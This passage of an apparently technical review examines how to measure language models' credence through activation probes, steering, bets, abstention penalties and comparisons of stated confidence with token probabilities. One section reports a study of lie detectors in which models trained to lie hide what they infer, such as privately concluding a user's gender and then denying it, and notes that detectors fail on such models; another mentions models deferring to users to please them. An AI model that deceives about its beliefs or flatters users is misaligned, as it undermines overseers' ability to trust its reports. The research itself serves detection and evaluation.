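| Shuffled labels | Assign the training labels at random | The probe still does better than chance |
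| Text-only baseline | Train a classifier on the words alone, with the same labels | The classifier does about as well |
| New domain | Test on subjects or formats absent from training | Performance collapses |
| Steering | Add the probe's direction to the activations | The model's behaviour doesn't change |

Shuffling the labels reveals mistakes such as overlap between the training and test questions. Sarfati and colleagues' probes fell to about chance under this control, as they should. But a probe that had learned which subjects are difficult would also fall to about chance, because shuffling breaks the link between subject and accuracy.

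A text-only baseline tests that possibility more directly. If a small classifier can predict the model's errors from the words of the question and answer, the probe may be doing the same. Sarfati and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning didn't explain the GLM-4.5-Air result, but length is only one feature of a text. Even if the probe clearly outperformed a text classifier, that wouldn't rule out the possibility, because a large model's activations contain much richer information about a question's subject than a small classifier could extract from the words.

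In new domains, a probe can no longer rely on error rates specific to its training questions. The EF-8B probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports questions and to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The probe was still better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, which had errors of 0.089 and 0.178, but an error of 0.140 is too large for judging whether a stated 80% should have been 70%.

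Changing the evidence within a single question is a more demanding test. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompts one at a time, or inserted misleading ones, and compared how a probe's reading and the stated forecast changed. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but left the written reasoning essentially unchanged, and the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of them.

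The probe therefore does more than assign a fixed difficulty to each question. Here it detects influence that the reasoning omits, although Sarfati and colleagues call it a lie detector. The probe agreed with the stated forecast in most of these cases, so the result is not evidence that the forecast was dishonest.

Steering is the most direct test of whether a model uses a direction in its activations. If the direction represents credence, moving the activations along it should change the model's stated confidence and its other choices, such as which bets it accepts and which questions it declines. Miao and Ungar steered Llama 3.1 8B with a stated-confidence direction and moved its average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. This shows that the direction affects the model's reports. They didn't steer with the accuracy direction, which is the better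 candidate for credence, so it remains unclear whether the model uses that direction.

A steering effect can also result from mere disruption, because a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any output. Kumaran and colleagues guarded against this by applying the same changes to a neighbouring token and checking that the altered activations stayed within the normal range. An evaluator should also confirm that opposite changes have opposite effects and that the steered model can still answer the questions.

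### Negation, lies and translated activations

Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated sentences, which shows why the choice of test questions matters. A probe that had learned only that "Paris", "capital" and "France" belong together would do well on affirmative statements, but it would also rate "Paris is not the capital of France" as true.

More varied training data can rule out particular mistakes of this kind, but people can label only statements whose truth they know. On such statements, "true" and "true and widely accepted" may get the same labels. The two differ on disputed or unsolved questions, where an evaluator most needs the probe and has no labels to check it with.

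One response, *contrast-consistent search*, trains a probe on pairs such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat" without labelling which is true. The probe gives each statement a reading between 0 and 1, and training penalises it when the two readings don't add up to 1. A second penalty, the square of the lower reading, stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 have a total penalty of 0.16, whereas 0.99 and 0.01 have a penalty of only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the readings towards certainty whatever the model's credence is. A probe that detects the word "not" can also keep both penalties low, unless the researcher first removes that difference from the activations.

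Herrmann and Levinstein's own response was their coherence criterion. The newer confidence probes mostly avoid the issue because they estimate whether a model's answer is right, not whether a sentence is true. An evaluator who wants a credence in a diagnosis still faces it, and should also test the probe on negated diagnoses, including for patients unlike those in the training data.

Recent work on lie detection gives another reason for caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested two activation probes and a classifier based on token probabilities. The median balanced accuracy of these detectors, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told models to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on 13 models trained to lie. One of these models reasoned privately that the user was female, used feminine grammar when translating into French, and denied knowing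 the user's gender when asked.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They also point out that the test is circular, because researchers can't know that a model is lying until they establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They relied on the models' written reasoning, so their results apply only to beliefs that appear there. Measuring credence is harder still, because an exaggerated claim of 90% confidence may differ from the model's underlying belief only in degree.

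Other tools translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now gives more attention to monitoring models through their activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that produces readable explanations, but its training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Even if an explanation such as "unsure of the date" were faithful, an evaluator would still have to decide whether it meant a credence of 0.4 or 0.7.

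## Inferring credence from bets and abstentions

An evaluator can learn something about a model's credence from the bets it accepts, without reading its activations or asking it for a number. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey described an old way of measuring how strongly people believe something, which is to offer them bets and find the lowest odds they will accept. He thought the method basically sound but inexact, because people may enjoy or dislike gambling, an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. Similar problems arise with language models.

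### Odds, penalties and thresholds

Suppose a bet on rain wins *r* units if it rains and loses 1 unit if it doesn't. If a model's credence in rain is *c*, its expected gain is *cr* − (1 − *c*). The bet is worth taking when this is zero or more, which means

*c* ≥ 1 / (*r* + 1)

The threshold is 0.20 at odds of 4:1 and 0.33 at 2:1. A model that accepts the first bet and refuses the second therefore has an *implied probability* of rain between 0.20 and 0.33. If the same model states a 60% chance of rain, that conflicts with its refusal of the 2:1 bet, which at a credence of 0.60 would gain 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 units on average.

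Abstention works the same way. Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses *L* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. The expected score for answering is *c* − (1 − *c*)*L*, where *c* is now the credence that the answer is right, so answering is worthwhile when

*c* ≥ *L* / (1 + *L*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Credence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
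| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

A single choice only shows whether the credence is above or below a threshold. A model that answers when the penalty is 3 and abstains when it is 10 has an implied probability between 0.75 and 0.91, which fits a stated confidence of 80% or 90% equally well. Testing more penalties between 3 and 10 would narrow the range. The evaluator should present each penalty in a new conversation, so that the model doesn't adjust one choice to match another.

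Inferring credence from bets and abstentions doesn't require an answer key, which makes it attractive for forecasts and open questions. It works only if the model maximises its expected score under the payoffs it was given.

### Why a model might refuse a good bet

Risk aversion alone can produce the choices in the rain example. Suppose a model has $100, a credence of 0.60 in rain, and bets that each require an $85 stake. Suppose it also maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling its money is always worth the same to it. At 2:1 it would end with $270 or $15. The expected change in the logarithm is 0.6 ln 2.70 + 0.4 ln 0.15 = −0.16, so it should refuse. At 4:1 it would end with $440 or $15. The expected change is +0.13, so it should accept. An evaluator who ignored risk aversion would infer a credence between 0.20 and 0.33 instead of 0.60. The distortion almost disappears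 if the stake is $1.

But a language model usually has no money to lose. It may refuse a pretend bet because it learned in training to avoid gambling, or accept a bad one because nothing is at stake. It may also ignore the scoring rule and answer every question, as it would for an ordinary user. A choice made for any of these reasons is compatible with almost any credence. Smolin and Wilder cite studies reporting that the framing of a problem can also affect the choice.

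Offering the opposite bet is a cheap way to detect some of these cases. A model that refuses 2:1 on rain should have a credence in rain of at most 0.33, and one that refuses 2:1 against rain should have a credence of at least 0.67. No credence satisfies both conditions. A model that refuses both bets is avoiding bets or ignoring the odds, and the evaluator can't convert its refusals into a probability. (Some tests, such as Yamin and colleagues', leave the payoffs unknown instead of assuming that the model accepts the stated ones.)

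### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of seven models with their behaviour in three settings. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In a warm-up, each model could bet up to $100 on a fair coin in a market that put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. A bettor who maximises expected money should stake the full $100 on the underpriced side, while one who maximises expected log wealth should stake a third of that. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

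The main test used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues first obtained each model's probability, either as a stated figure or from token probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs. Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. When the models had to maximise log wealth, most of them placed bets further from the optimum than a bet of zero.

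Each model mostly bet on the same sides whether it was maximising money or log wealth, with a correlation of about 90%. Something consistent was therefore guiding these bets, but it didn't match either measure of confidence.

One possible explanation is that the model treats the market price as evidence. Suppose it thinks an event is 60% likely, sees a market price of 30% and moves to 45%. If it maximizes expected log wealth, its best bet from $100 falls from $43 to $21. Learning from the market could therefore explain bets of the wrong size, but it couldn't easily explain bets on the wrong side, because any estimate between 30% and 60% is still above the market price.

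A misunderstanding of odds could explain the inconsistent bets. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 40% and the market gives it 20%. The model should bet that the event will happen, because the market underprices it. A model that just bets on the more likely outcome will bet against the event, and Pal and colleagues would count that bet as inconsistent even if 40% was the model's real credence. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The betting results are therefore good evidence that an evaluator can't read these models' bets as probabilities, but weaker evidence that the models' stated probabilities were insincere.

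The other two settings made no assumption about payoffs. In one, a model could either answer a trivia question itself or call a search tool that it was told gave reliably correct answers. Models may reasonably differ in how unsure they must be before they search, so Pal and colleagues tested only whether searching became rarer as confidence rose. They scored this with a rank correlation, where +1 means perfect consistency. Most correlations were positive but well below 1. Those for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities were close to zero.

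In the last setting, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defer to the user more often when its credence in the answer is low. The models were moderately consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. A model trained to please its users might defer regardless of its credence, so this test partly measures a general tendency to defer.

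Consistency averaged 0.61 when Pal and colleagues measured confidence by answer frequency, 0.47 with token probabilities and 0.36 with stated confidence. The averages aren't a fair ranking of the three credence measures, because the measures weren't all used in the same tests. The researchers used answer frequency only in the user challenges, and only for the open models, and they used stated confidence only in the betting and search tests.

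Small changes to the prompt also affected the user-challenge results. Asking the open models to add a percentage to their first answer raised the answer-frequency score by 0.19, while telling them to stick to beliefs they were confident in raised it by 0.12. Perhaps the models stayed consistent with the figure they had stated. Asking for the credence may therefore have changed the behaviour that was supposed to check it, which is close to Ramsey's worry about bets.

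Other experiments found much better agreement between models' stated credences and their choices. *Steering the Herd* (2025) simulates agents learning from one another whether a product, such as a car, is good. It offered models the product at various prices. A buyer who gains 1 unit from a good product should accept any price below its credence that the product is good. The models' choices implied credences close to the ones they reported. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) likewise found that models' stated beliefs about which experimental conditions were promising agreed well with the experiments they proposed. In both cases the choice followed directly from the belief, whereas in Pal and colleagues' market the model also had to compare its probability with a price and work out which side was underpriced.

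A model's actions can match its beliefs even when those beliefs are inaccurate. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where that piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 0.5 probability of being royal, but only one was. The captures fit the stated belief, so a consistency test would find little wrong, although some captures may have been good chess moves anyway. The error seems to be in the credence. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* studied whether models take on tasks when failure carries a penalty, and found that every model was overconfident. Such a model may attempt a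 hopeless task because it expects to succeed, not because it ignores the penalty.

### Stakes in play money

If a model can choose how much to bet, the size of its stake might measure its credence more finely than a yes or no. Todasco (2025) tried this in a small pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Three models predicted whether each of six other models had answered each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They started with a million units of an invented currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

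| Stake (LLMCoin) | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes went with better predictions, but this may be partly because of when the bets were made. The questions came in four rounds, and the models saw the results after each one. Their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their money also grew, so the average amount they could stake on each of a round's 150 bets rose from about 6,700 to about 29,000 coins. Even if stakes had nothing to do with confidence within a round, large ones would have been more common in the later, more accurate rounds. In one run, Qwen 3 Max staked a single coin on every question in the first round. Those 150 bets make up a sixth of the group with the smallest stakes, and they probably reflect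 caution about an unfamiliar game rather than doubt about each answer.

Comparing stakes within each round would remove most of this effect, but it still wouldn't turn a stake into a credence. At even odds, a model that cares only about its expected winnings should put 100,000 on each of its ten surest predictions in the first round and one coin on nearly everything else, so a prediction with a credence of 0.95 could get the same one-coin stake as one with a credence of 0.6. A more cautious model would spread its money. Todasco didn't ask for probabilities, so the stakes can't be compared with any, and the study covers only nine runs with stakes, all on questions with clear answers. Stake size may rank a model's predictions by confidence, but the study can't show what credence a stake of 20,000 represents.

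### Penalties that barely changed abstention

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested the abstention rule directly with a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points and "ABSTAIN" would score 0. The models had to state their confidence with any answer they gave. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

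As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the confidence needed to justify an answer rose from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed. For penalties of 10 or more on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.675, yet its decisions matched the threshold rule only 0.5% of the time. Instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference for any of them.

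The models more plausibly ignored the penalty than weighed it. If they had weighed it, these choices would imply a credence of at least 0.99 in nearly every answer, on exams where they were often wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have a strong habit of answering. They also accept that a model's real credence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's decisions with the ones its stated confidence would justify. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-nano's score, divided by 1 plus the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004. They take such gains as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. But a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which is better than any of the ten models scored under the new rule. The gains on this exam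 may therefore come mostly from answering fewer questions, so they aren't good evidence that the stated confidence was informative.

On the school mathematics problems, the same rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score at high penalties, from 0.005 to 0.002. The model's average stated confidence was 0.81, but it was right much more often, so answering was the better decision. An evaluator who saw only that the model's choices conflicted with its stated confidence might have blamed the choices instead of the stated confidence. It takes a further calculation to separate the score lost to bad decisions from the score lost to mistaken credences.

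### Abstention that followed confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase experiment and found that models abstain when their confidence is low.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no chance to abstain, and got 63.7% right. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave its chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions. They also showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

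The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt urged caution and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%. Its scaled probability from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could retrieve relevant material. At a scaled probability of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain. The fitted abstention curve fell gradually, from about 73% at a scaled probability of 57% to about 27% at 97%.

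If the 77% threshold were a credence, GPT-4o would have been acting as though a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as much as a right answer gained (0.77 / 0.23). But the threshold depends on the scaling constant, which was 4.1. With only two plausible options, a scaled probability of 0.77 corresponds to an unscaled one of 0.993. A different constant would move the threshold, but GPT-4o would still abstain more on questions with lower probabilities, so the evidence that abstention follows confidence would remain.

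In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it answered 500 questions. They built a confidence direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Across layers 30 to 40, this rate rose to 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

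Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This division is less informative than it looks because Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability from the abstention option to the answers is almost the same as changing the decision. The steering direction came from the model's preference for answering over abstaining, so it may represent willingness to answer instead of belief that the answer is right.

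Later work on Gemma 4 31B partly answers this objection. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran extracted a direction associated with stated confidence from activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. Steering along this direction still changed whether the model later stood by its answer. A probe on activations from the same point predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.66.

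The fourth phase of the original study gave models an explicit threshold. The prompt told them to answer only if they were more than, say, 70% confident, and otherwise to ask for help from a better-informed model. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, so the instruction worked, but GPT-4o didn't apply it exactly. Its fitted point of indifference was roughly

threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

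with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, an obedient model would be indifferent at a threshold of 80%. GPT-4o was indifferent at about 46%, which means that it often abstained when its scaled probability was well above the level it had been told to use. The multiplier was 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma also ignored the original wording, abstaining less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best at a threshold of 100%. A single prompt could easily have led them to conclude that Gemma couldn't act on its confidence.

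### What stated confidence adds to the prediction

Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so each seems to contain information about the decision that the other lacks.

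*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* examined that extra information. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Across models, datasets and prompts, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the four models that didn't reason first, Kumaran also removed the part of the ten-level ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but had almost no relation to correctness (0.49).

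Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of whether it is right. The result also fits the view that stated confidence expresses an ordinary credence that contains errors. Suppose a model is too sure of its answers about music and not sure enough of its answers about chemistry, and the token probabilities don't share these biases. Its ratings would then contain a component, missing from the token probabilities, that predicts which answers it stands by but not which are right. In the terms used here, that component would be credence error, and the model would be reporting it honestly. The experiment makes it unlikely that the component is additional knowledge of the truth, but it could still be a mistaken belief.

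### Using credence while ignoring the payoffs

The two abstention studies can both be right. Suppose a model has credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in its answers to three questions, and abstains whenever its credence is below 0.4. It will decline the first question and answer the other two, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. But it should answer all three if the penalty is 0.1 and none if the penalty is 10. Wang and colleagues would find that the model's abstention rate doesn't respond to risk, while Kumaran and colleagues would find that its confidence perfectly predicts when it abstains.

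The evaluator can still use such choices to rank credences, since the model declined the answer with the lowest credence. But the thresholds implied by the penalties are unreliable. Taking the penalty of 10 at face value would imply a credence of at least 0.91 in the second answer, when it is really 0.5.

A model might keep its own cutoff because training fixed how heavily it weighs mistakes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second study by Yamin and colleagues, who found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. Arithmetic may also be part of the problem. The prompt in Kumaran and colleagues' fourth phase stated the required confidence, whereas the models in RiskEval had to work out that a penalty of 10 calls for 91%. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions with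 each kind of instruction. If "answer only if you are more than 91% sure" changes the model's behaviour and "a wrong answer costs 10 points" doesn't, the model can act on its confidence but isn't converting the penalty into a threshold.

The studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. They mostly used different models. Kumaran and colleagues' prompts encouraged caution or offered outside help, while RiskEval only listed the scores.

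Before calculating an implied probability, an evaluator should vary the payoffs and check that the model's choices respond. If they respond but follow a distorted rule, as GPT-4o's did, correcting for the distortion requires estimating the rule. Kumaran and colleagues could fit GPT-4o's rule only because they already had scaled token probabilities to use as its confidence. A credence inferred with that rule would inherit any fault in those probabilities, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on them.

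Bets with known chances offer a way round this. The evaluator can tell the model that a bag holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, then offer bets on the colour of a random draw. The model's credence in red should be 0.7, so its choices show how it treats odds at that credence. Pal and colleagues used a coin toss as a simple version of this check. The evaluator can then interpret bets on the diagnosis or the forecast in the same way, though a model may be more willing to bet on a known chance than on its own judgement.

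## How often the measures disagree

The choice between stated confidence, answer frequency, token probability and the other measures would matter little if they usually gave the same number. The table shows three of these measures for a model's answers to five invented questions.

| Question | Stated confidence | Answer frequency | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
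| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Stated confidence and answer frequency have the same average but rank the answers in opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −1. An evaluator who compared only the averages would think the model reported its confidence faithfully, although the two measures differ by 0.24 on a typical question. Stated confidence and token probability rank the answers identically, but every token probability is 0.2 lower.

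The measures can also disagree about whether a model overstates or understates its credence in a single answer. For question E, the model states 50% confidence, which is 0.4 below its answer frequency of 0.9 but 0.2 above its token probability of 0.3.

If stated confidence is always 0.2 above token probability, adding 0.2 to every token probability would make the two match. This correction assumes that stated confidence is at the right level, which a test of honesty is meant to check. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two measures on the same answers from five models and found large differences in level. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Token probability was therefore closer to accuracy, though not necessarily closer to the models' internal credence.

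### Early comparisons

*Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) studied disagreements between the probability a model gave a factual statement and a probe's reading of the same model. In most of the disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early language models, one of the two measures was uncertain. For example, a probe reading of 0.80 and a statement probability of 0.45 fall on opposite sides of 0.5, but the gap may reflect only uncertainty or poor calibration. A model that concealed its belief would more plausibly produce confident contradictions, such as 0.95 against 0.05. Counting how often the two measures fall on opposite sides of 0.5 does not distinguish between these cases.

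*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods of estimating a model's confidence on eight open-weight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. One task was to tell true statements from false ones, such as "Victor Hugo was born in China". The other was to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Trained probes were the most reliable method on both tasks, and most of the other methods performed at about chance on the second.

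The comparison favoured the probes, because only they were trained on labelled examples. The token-probability method was also weak by design on the second task, where the estimate had to come before the answer, so it used the probabilities of the words in the question. Mahaut and colleagues scored each method against the truth and not against the other methods, so their results show which method best predicted correctness, but not how often two methods disagreed about the same answer.

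Their rewording test reveals more about single answers. They paraphrased each statement in about eight ways and found that every method's overall score stayed fairly stable. The probe's readings also hardly moved for many facts, but for some facts the readings had a standard deviation of as much as 0.5 across the paraphrases.

### Three measures on the same questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared the measures directly. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, three on facts and three on mathematics, and pre-registered their hypotheses and pass marks. For each question they recorded the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and the reading of a probe at the end of the prompt. They had trained the probe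 to predict whether the sampled answers would vary more than usual.

Pooled over all models and question sets, stated confidence and the probe readings had a rank correlation of only 0.086. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most combinations of model and question set, but some of that agreement arises because the probe was trained on the sampled answers. On factual questions, the probe may also have relied on the questions' wording. In 9 of 11 combinations, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the question.

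The pooled correlation depends heavily on whether the measures are first adjusted to known accuracy. When Ghosh and colleagues made this adjustment, separately for each combination, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty. If a model is right 80% of the time on school arithmetic and 20% of the time on obscure facts, both adjusted measures will be near 0.8 for arithmetic and near 0.2 for obscure facts, so they will correlate strongly overall even if they are unrelated within each subject. An evaluator interested in single answers should therefore calculate the correlation within each question set.

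Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence in three ways. The model gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If all three measures drew on one stable level of confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues set the minimum correlation at 0.60.

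| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.07 |
| Label and decision to answer | 0.25 |

Ordinary noise probably can't account for correlations this low. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate the same answers twice, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. If two measures track the same quantity and are each that noisy, they should also correlate at about 0.63. The Qwen models may be noisier than Gemma, but for noise alone to explain even the highest of the three correlations, two sets of their ratings for the same answers would have to correlate at only about 0.25.

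More importantly, the numbers barely varied. The models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern in instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. If nearly every rating is between 90 and 100, the ranking depends on whether the model happened to write 95 or 97. The low correlations then show that the number contains little information about the particular answer, but they don't show that the model believed one thing and reported another.

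The decisions to pass are harder to dismiss. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile at any credence above 2/3, yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. As with bets that contradict statements, either the stated confidence was inflated or the models didn't apply the payoffs.

### What similar calibration errors can hide

Two measures can have similar calibration errors even if one is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into parts that keep these qualities separate:

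Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Both averages weight each group by its size. *Uncertainty* is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate, so it is the same for every measure applied to the same answers.

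Suppose 30 of 100 answers are right. One measure assigns 0.3 to every answer. Another assigns 0.6 to 50 answers, 25 of them right, and 0.2 to the other 50, 5 of them right.

| Measure | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The constant measure is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. The other measure is slightly miscalibrated but has a lower (better) Brier score, because it separates answers that are right half the time from answers that are right a tenth of the time.

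Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast. Across all the questions available for each measure, the expected calibration errors were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for answer agreement, and the differences were within statistical error. Because each measure covered a different set of questions, they repeated the comparison on the 842 questions that had all three measures. The models answered 28% of these correctly, so the uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.202.

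| Measure | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Answer agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

(The parts add up only approximately, because answers in the same group don't all have the same confidence.)

Answer agreement had twice the calibration error of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and the best Brier score. An evaluator who chose by calibration error would have picked stated confidence, the least informative measure. Stated confidence was well calibrated only because Ghosh and colleagues had already adjusted it using known answers. The adjusted values stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never rose above 0.50.

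The same bunching distorts counts of how often the two measures fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Adjusted stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.5, almost any answer with high agreement counted as an understatement of confidence. An earlier run of the analysis had 90 such questions and only 9 with high stated confidence and low agreement. This imbalance doesn't establish a strong tendency to understate confidence. All 90 questions came from just two combinations of model and question set, and without the cutoff, the average difference between the measures was −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114.

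As with correctness probes, higher resolution makes a measure a better predictor of correctness, but not necessarily a better measure of credence.

### The same answer in different contexts

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated confidence was usually better for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, often with half the calibration error. Other studies have found the opposite for some questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the result can depend on where researchers read the token probability.

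They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a short answer and the probability that it was correct, using four sets of questions. They then kept the answers, the stated probabilities and the marks for correctness fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. (They used the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so length didn't matter.)

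| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Token probability separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did after the bare question, but better than stated confidence did in the original prompt. So the context changed both the level of token probability and how it ranked the answers. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, with 95% intervals that excluded a tie in both contexts. Judged by calibration error, the better measure also changed in 8 combinations.

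Most of the change came from the instruction. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess was alone enough to turn an average AUROC lead of 0.153 for stated confidence into a lead of 0.019 for token probability. The phrasing of the answer is a plausible reason, since after a bare question a model may be about to write a full sentence instead of a short answer. This explanation fits the results when the models only had to choose a lettered option and the plainer prompt also asked for just a letter, where the context mattered much less for four of the five models.

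The rule for marking answers also affects how much the measures disagree. Marking by exact match instead of a looser rule changed the difference in calibration error between the two measures by 0.181 on average after the bare question, but by only 0.005 in the original prompt.

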